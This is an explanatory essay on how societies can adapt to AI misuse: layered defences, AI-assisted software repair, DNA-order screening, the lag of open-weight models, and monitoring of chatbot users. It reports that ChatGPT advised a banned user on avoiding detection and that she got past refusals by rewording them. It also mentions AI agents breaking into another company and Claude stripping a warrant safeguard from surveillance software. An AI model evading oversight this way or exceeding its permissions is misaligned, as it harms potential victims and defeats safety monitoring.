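*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route from an AI ability to damage into five steps. A developer builds the ability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards inside AI services act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Avoidance reduces harmful use, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does.

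One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to hack essential services, such as a power grid. To avoid the attack, states could agree to help each other trace and prosecute the hackers, and watch grid networks for intruders. To defend against it, the grid's operator could use AI to find and repair flaws in its own software, and share warnings with other operators. If the power goes out anyway, hospitals can switch to generators while engineers restart the grid using a plan they have practised, and a compensation scheme can spread the cost.

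The effects of these layers multiply. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the share that succeed and remedy halves the damage from each success, the expected damage falls to an eighth, even though none of the three works especially well alone. But not every layer works against every attack. The threat of prosecution won't deter people who expect to die, and remedy can do little for people an epidemic has already killed.

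To choose such measures, a society has to assess the risk, compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. For the grid, somebody would test whether new AI models can attack its control software, the operator would compare the cost of repairs with the cost of backups, and drills would test whether the changes helped. This cycle would start again with the next model. Bernardi and colleagues use the word "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep doing this.

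American research agencies started one such cycle early by funding the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build software that repairs other software, before attackers were known to have anything similar. In the 2025 final, the entries found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. But smoking is a discouraging precedent, since governments took decades to act after its dangers were widely known.

Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that any particular measure is worth its cost. They want adaptation to complement restrictions on AI, and they recommend staged release, in which a company makes a model available to a few users first, because it gives everyone else time to adapt.

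### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that changes to a model can prevent misuse, rely more heavily on adaptation. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to reorganise them. A new AI method likewise has to become a product, find its first users and then change how organisations work. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides this process into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. He and Kapoor infer that societies have time to build defences downstream of the model.

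Slow adoption of AI protects jobs, but it is a handicap in security because criminals can adopt it faster than defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption, much as fraudsters start using new models before the police do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a similar objection from Papadatos, a critic of open models, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

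Kapoor and Narayanan's case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They say automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these tools, yet they mainly benefited defenders, who know their own systems better and paid for much of the development. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down some of the largest websites. The comparison is also weakened by a difference between the older tools and AI. The older tools found flaws, but attackers usually needed scarce expertise to exploit them, and AI now supplies much of that expertise too.

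The follow-up essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unforeseen abilities justify "extraordinary" government restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it is taken before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, so Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a government trying to keep an AI ability scarce would need more and more control, first over companies' models, then over open-weight models, and eventually perhaps over what researchers publish.

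They also explain why the United States has done so little of what they recommend. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and local bodies to cooperate for years, which American government is bad at, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by himself. This makes their plan less realistic than it first appears. Resilience spares AI companies the cost of restrictions, but hospitals, schools and taxpayers have to pay for better defences.

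### The offence–defence balance

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. One way to measure it is how much a defender has to spend to offset each pound an attacker spends. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that as both sides invest more, the balance can shift towards attackers at first and towards defenders later.

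Software flaws show why. Suppose a program has $V$ flaws. Attackers find a share $x$ of them, and defenders independently find the same share and repair a fraction $f$ of what they find. The number of flaws that attackers can use is then

$$U = Vx(1-fx)$$

For a program with 100 flaws:

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair a quarter |
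|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 70 |
| 99% | 1 | 74 |

In the model, if defenders repair every flaw they find, the number of flaws attackers can use rises as tools improve until each side finds half of all flaws, then falls towards zero. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, the number never falls, however good the tools become. The model leaves out new code, which brings new flaws, and assumes that attackers and defenders get equally good tools at the same time. But it suggests that repair matters more than discovery once AI has made flaws easy to find.

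Defenders can apply a fix faster in some fields than in others. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They considered, among other factors, whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to spread. A software company can write one fix and send it to hundreds of millions of devices overnight, at almost no cost per device.

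Nobody can update people's bodies like that. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain gave the first authorised doses of a fully tested vaccine that December, which was very fast for a vaccine. A year later, more than four in ten people worldwide still hadn't had a dose. Manufacturers have to make each dose, somebody has to inject it, people can refuse it, and the virus keeps spreading in the meantime.

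### Repairing software with AI

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) announced for the Linux Foundation that these defenders included maintainers of open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software.

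Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows what a well-staffed defender can do with such a model. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers credit more capable models and their own better methods of steering them and filtering out false reports. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Anthropic reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them serious and sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

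Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't keep up with reports of security flaws. Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, quotes Anthropic's count of 1,596 flaws reported privately to 281 projects by 22 May, of which maintainers were known to have repaired 97, or 6 per cent. Even if they made all 97 repairs in the six weeks after the programme's launch, repairing the other 1,499 would take nearly two years at that rate. They repaired a larger share of the most serious flaws, 75 of 530, according to a news report reposted on longform.social. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design repairs and were already struggling with worthless AI-written bug reports. The repair rates may look worse than they are because many of the reports were probably only weeks old.

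The security company VulnCheck considered the work of Anthropic's researchers promising but found little public evidence of what Glasswing had achieved. It searched public records of software flaws and found 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly to Glasswing. Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret until they have repaired it, so one would expect a low public count early on. But the secrecy also means outsiders cannot check most of the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic claims.

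A repair protects nobody until the people who run the software install it, and they were getting slower at this before Mythos existed. According to SecurityWeek's report on Verizon's annual study of data breaches, organisations fully patched only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to patch fully rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations typically had 50 per cent more of these flaws to deal with. Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so they don't reflect the large number of flaws discovered in 2026. The 26 per cent is uncomfortably close to the table's right-hand column, though it isn't quite the same measure as the model's $f$.

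Slow installation is also becoming more dangerous, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that its models can now work out attacks from published repairs, a job that used to require scarce experts. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, produced working attacks from Firefox repairs that were public but hadn't yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw from little more than a rumour, before the repair was public. Open-source projects often discuss repairs publicly, so they may have to do more of this work privately or release updates much faster.

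Attackers can use open models in this way, but so can defenders whom Anthropic didn't invite. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more, which is true if the other targets install it.

### Screening DNA orders

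Biological defences can also restrict supplies. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it to a written sequence, and somebody who wanted to build a virus from its sequence would normally need such a supplier. When a supplier screens an order, software compares it with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the product. If something looks wrong, a specialist reviews the order and may refuse it or report the customer. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the plan from a chatbot or a textbook.

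Tests have found serious gaps in suppliers' screening. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped it disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, in an experiment the FBI had approved. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and the sales were legal.

A 2025 study in *Science* by Wittmann and colleagues, led by researchers at Microsoft, tested whether AI could make screening fail. They used AI design tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, and found that screening programs missed many of them. They told the programs' makers privately, and after updates the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins for the study, so that judgment is a prediction. The result is still encouraging, because screening is done by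 software and can therefore be improved faster than vaccination can.

How well screening works depends heavily on the weakest suppliers and on whether suppliers share information. Suppose each supplier catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders. A buyer who could approach ten suppliers without consequences would have a 65 per cent chance of finding one that shipped. If the first refusal led to a report that every other supplier and the police could see, his chance would be 10 per cent.

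The law doesn't yet require anything so complete. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it didn't cover private buyers. President Trump ordered a revised version in May 2025, due within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. Britain's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory if the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. Many of the largest suppliers have screened voluntarily since they formed a consortium in 2009, and they bear costs that less careful competitors avoid.

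### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks governments should plan these defences around how long a dangerous ability takes to spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists cause mass death and that societies aren't ready. She doubts that anybody can keep such AI from terrorists indefinitely.

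Each new leading model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability drops quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and a company's claim two years later that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. A terrorist needs only a model good enough for his attack. Toner compares the problem to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

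Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. Companies can lengthen it by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can help by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She says governments should use the buffer to prepare defences such as DNA screening, stockpiles of masks and help for power grid operators. She offers these only as sketches because she isn't an expert in either field. She also warns that the strategy may well fail if several new threats arrive within a few years.

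Estimates of the buffer's length depend on what is measured:

- For general ability, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.
- For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks.
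- In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a cyber lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

The real lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private tests, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. UK AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict when open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

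Developers of open models can add a little time by delaying release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's files for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Two weeks is less than half the median time organisations take to install a patch.

How much changes during a buffer depends on how fast AI improves. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. That estimate now looks too slow. In May 2026, AISI put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a related METR measure, based on software tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

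If the best open models lag the best closed ones by $L$ months, and the length of tasks models can handle doubles every $D$ months, the best closed models can handle tasks $2^{L/D}$ times as long. With a six-month lag, that is 1.7 times as long at a doubling time of eight months and about 2.7 times at 4.2 months. Faster progress therefore gives defenders who have the best models a larger advantage over attackers who have only open ones. But most hospitals don't have people who could use that advantage, and they would also face new threats more often.

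Past defences have mostly taken longer than four to seven months:

| Defence | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Fully patching a software flaw known to be under attack | 43 days (median) |
| First authorised doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, after publication of the genome | 11 months |
| Reinforced cockpit doors on US airliners, after 11 September 2001 | 19 months |
| Compulsory refunds for British bank-transfer fraud, after a voluntary code | over 5 years |
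| DNA screening, since the large suppliers formed their consortium | 17 years so far, still partly voluntary |

Only the software repair would fit within the buffer, and many organisations don't finish even that. But preparation can shorten these times. Vaccine makers moved so fast in 2020 because scientists had spent many years on the underlying methods, and a government that had already written a screening law could bring it into force within months. Haste can also do harm. In 2015 a reinforced cockpit door kept the captain of the Germanwings flight out while his co-pilot crashed the plane.

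An early warning is also useful only if people act on it. When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said in early 2025 that its models were close to being able to do this. If open models trail in biology by eight months or less, they should have reached the same level before the end of that year. They may still give novices little practical help, since the biology trial found no clear benefit from the best models of mid-2025. But during the same months of 2025, the United States missed its own deadline for new screening rules.

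## Watching for dangerous people before they act

When defences aren't ready in time, a society can still try to find attackers before they act, through preventive policing. In the mildest form, a company monitors its customers' accounts and occasionally calls the police. Police and intelligence services go further when they search for people with violent plans, and Bostrom has described a system that would watch everybody on Earth. All of these approaches face the same difficulty of picking out a few dangerous people from a huge number of harmless ones.

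### What AI companies do now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles threats of violence. Software scans conversations and account behaviour for signs of danger. Trained staff read whatever it flags, along with the surrounding conversation, and can close the account. They send the most worrying cases for deeper investigation, and the company tells the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to other people. Users can appeal against a ban.

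OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people referred were dangerous.

OpenAI reports child abuse far more often than threats of violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. American law requires online services to report child abuse material they find, but there is no comparable federal duty to report threats of violence. Software can also recognise a known image by comparing it with a list, but no such list exists of what people type before they commit murder.

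Police can also ask for data themselves. OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order or warrant, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Governments asked OpenAI for the content of conversations 146 times in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. Emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the earlier 10.

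Anthropic also closes accounts and has passed technical details of attacks to partners. A banned offender can still sign up with a competitor, but the shared details can help other companies recognise him.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). The company banned her but didn't tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

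She soon opened a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that she told ChatGPT about the ban and it suggested how to avoid being flagged again. It sometimes refused to discuss violence, but she got past the refusals by repeating or rewording her requests. She continued for eight months. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found the second account only after her name became public.

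Later that month O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

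*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, according to *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Altman apologised to the town in April. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contained warning signs.

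Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government have filed 41 lawsuits in California against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss them all. The company argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech and that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone. A man whose wife died at the school compares ChatGPT to a psychotherapist, who under California law must protect people threatened by a patient. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. In the case that created this duty, the therapist had alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. He later killed the woman he had threatened.

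Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting. The province may be right, but the police already knew the shooter. They had visited her home several times because of her mental health, and once seized guns there that they later returned to their lawful owner. OpenAI knew what she was writing but not about the visits or the guns, and a call could have let the police consider all of this together. Even so, the attack came eight months after OpenAI banned her, and officers can't guard somebody that long because of a conversation.

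At least one other person may have known more than OpenAI did. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy and allege that he discussed the plan with her, sent her money and told no one. If they are right, the check that accomplices can provide failed too.

The June 2025 decision looks worse in hindsight. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anybody.

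### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users and 120 of them, or one in ten million, are planning serious violence. Its software flags 99 per cent of those 120 people and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The software would be remarkably accurate for a judgment about intentions, but it would still produce about 1.2 million false alarms along with about 119 true ones.

If $b$ is the share of users who are planning violence, $s$ the share of planners flagged and $f$ the share of other users flagged, the chance that a flagged user is a planner is

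$$P(\text{planner} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}$$

Here, about one in 10,000 alarms is true. Catching every planner would add just one true alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate, $f$, to 0.01 per cent helps much more, but still leaves 120,000 false alarms.

The company therefore needs people to check the flags. At ten minutes each, 1.2 million flags would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 full-time reviewers for a year. A large AI company can afford that, but the reviewers also have to be extraordinarily accurate. If they recognise 90 per cent of the planners, the result depends on how many false alarms they pass to the police:

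| False alarms passed on | Harmless people referred | Planners referred | Referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12,000 | 107 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 | 107 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120 | 107 | 47% |

For about half the referrals to be right, reviewers must screen out all but one in every 10,000 false alarms. Rereading the conversation won't always achieve this, because if the software mistakes a novelist's murder scene for a real threat, a reviewer may too. Reviewers would do better with information from outside the chat, such as whether the user owns guns, but the police hold most of it.

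How accurate referrals need to be depends on what the police do with them. It may be acceptable for only 8 per cent of referrals to be right if an officer checks a few records and phones the person, but not if armed police break down the door. Some people who are referred but aren't planning violence may still need help, for instance because they are suicidal.

One referral apparently worked. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described in detail how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, which cites the German newspaper Bild. The FBI alerted investigators in Florida, where she lived. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning a gun. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but this threat was easier to assess than most because it was aimed at a specific person.

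### Detection or prevention

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues that detection matters more than prevention, both for misbehaving AI systems and for human users. For misuse, detection has some clear advantages. A filter has to judge a request within seconds, and a user it blocks finds out immediately and can try again. An investigator can spend days studying months of activity without revealing what gave the user away. Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 hackers through their pattern of activity.

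But detection protects people only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI detected the danger in Tumbler Ridge and then relied on a ban, which alerted the user that her messages had been noticed and left her free to come back.

Detection can also come too late. The first release of a pathogen may do most of the damage, so a company would want its model to refuse a request for help making one even if an investigator would probably notice the request the following week.

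### Governments that search for intent

Police and intelligence services were looking for violent intentions long before chatbots existed, with mixed results. In 2013 Chicago's police began using software to list the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) studied 426 people on an early version of the list. They were no more or less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because officers treated them as suspects. In 2014 a US government oversight board reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

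AI could make such searches more effective because a language model can read what people wrote, while phone records show only who called whom. AI also removes a practical limit on surveillance, since no agency could afford to have people read everyone's messages.

Software works much better when it screens only people whom somebody has already reported. If one in 1,000 of them were planning violence, rather than one in ten million across the whole population, about half the people flagged by the software in the earlier example would be planning violence, even before any human review. Software is therefore better suited to tasks like the FBI's ranking of calls to its tip line than to searching the whole population. This also makes ordinary people's warnings valuable. The US Secret Service examined 67 foiled school attacks in *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) and found that other students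 had often raised the alarm after a plotter told them or posted something.

Even when someone reports a dangerous person, officials may not intervene. Schools in England referred a teenager three times to Prevent, the government's counter-extremism programme, between 2019 and 2021. Officials closed the case each time, partly because he seemed to have no terrorist ideology, and in July 2024 he murdered three girls in Southport. A more accurate warning wouldn't have helped if officials still thought the case was outside their responsibility.

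### Bostrom's worldwide surveillance

Bostrom's proposal is meant for a world where a single missed attacker could devastate civilisation. In the most extreme version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and forwards anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other people and programs monitor the officers. Bostrom calculated that at $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global economic output.

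False alarms might not make this unworkable. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of eight billion people each day, it would raise eight million false alarms. At ten minutes each, about 170,000 officers a day could deal with them, a small number for the whole world. But officers would watch the average innocent person about once every three years, and the software would watch everyone all the time.

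Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, and he warns that a despotic government could use such a system to entrench its power. Even building it and leaving it switched off would be risky, since a later government could switch it on. He makes a conditional argument that people who distrust surveillance would presumably still accept much more of it if that were the only way to prevent whole regions from being destroyed.

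He adds that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before anyone invented the dangerous technology. That makes the condition very hard to meet in practice. A government would be asking people to give up nearly all their privacy because of a weapon nobody had made, and those people couldn't easily tell an honest warning from a pretext.

For known dangers, Bostrom suggests narrower measures, such as background checks and monitoring for staff in some biological laboratories. If 10,000 people worked in these laboratories, the same 0.1 per cent error rate would produce about ten false alarms. Nearly everyone flagged would still be innocent, but the laboratories could interview ten people discreetly, and they have good reason to be careful about who handles their pathogens.

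### Privacy, error and abuse

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts. If they expect a stranger to read these conversations, some will stop, including people who would have benefited from talking about violent feelings. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in June 2013, even though reading them was legal and few readers had reason to fear arrest. The effect on chatbot users might be smaller, because many already know that companies keep their messages, or larger, because the messages are more personal.

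Mistakes can do serious harm. Futurism reports the objection that sending armed police, who often lack suitable training, to someone in a mental-health crisis can make things worse. A malicious user could also pose as someone else and type threats to get police sent to that person's home. According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI has said that it avoids reporting too many people because a police visit can be distressing.

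Governments may also widen the definition of a dangerous person. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. An AI system that infers sympathies from posts can easily confuse critics of a war with supporters of terrorism, though supporters of the plan would call it counterterrorism. Claude removed a warrant requirement from the Malian surveillance system, which shows how little work it can take to remove a legal safeguard from software.

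Defenders of monitoring propose to limit it to a short list of serious crimes, require warrants and have independent auditors check the results. A short list leaves less room for political abuse, but it doesn't make monitoring for the listed crimes more accurate. Warrants protect people only when the police ask for data, because a company that chooses to report a user doesn't need one. Legislators could close part of this gap by letting the company send a name and a short summary but requiring a warrant for the rest of the conversations. In the United States, a law that forced companies to search everyone's chats might backfire, because courts could then treat the companies as agents of the government and exclude the evidence they found.

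An auditor could reread a random sample of flagged conversations and find out what happened to the people the company referred. That would give the public an estimate of the false-alarm rate, which a count of 200 referrals doesn't provide. Outsiders now struggle to get even basic information. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February 2026 for details of its policies and of the attacker's conversations, and in September ordered it to produce them. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company was challenging the order in court by the end of October.

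Somebody also has to decide when a company must call the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, wants a national threshold for reporting. Lawsuits alone could lead companies to report too many users. Suppose a missed attacker costs a company $50 million in damages, a referral costs it $500 in staff time, and people planning attacks carry them out unless the police hear about them. If a flagged user whom nobody has reviewed has a one in 10,000 chance of planning an attack, not reporting that user costs the company $5,000 on average. The company would save money by referring all 1.2 million flagged users without reviewing them. A legal threshold could prevent this if it protected companies from lawsuits when they had reviewed a case properly and decided not to report it.

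Monitoring may also drive away the people it is meant to find. If half the 120 planners moved to open-weight models on their own computers, the service would get about 59 true alarms and still 1.2 million false ones. The Tumbler Ridge attacker went back to the same chatbot after the company banned her, and other impulsive people may do the same. A group patiently planning to release a pathogen would be much more likely to leave.
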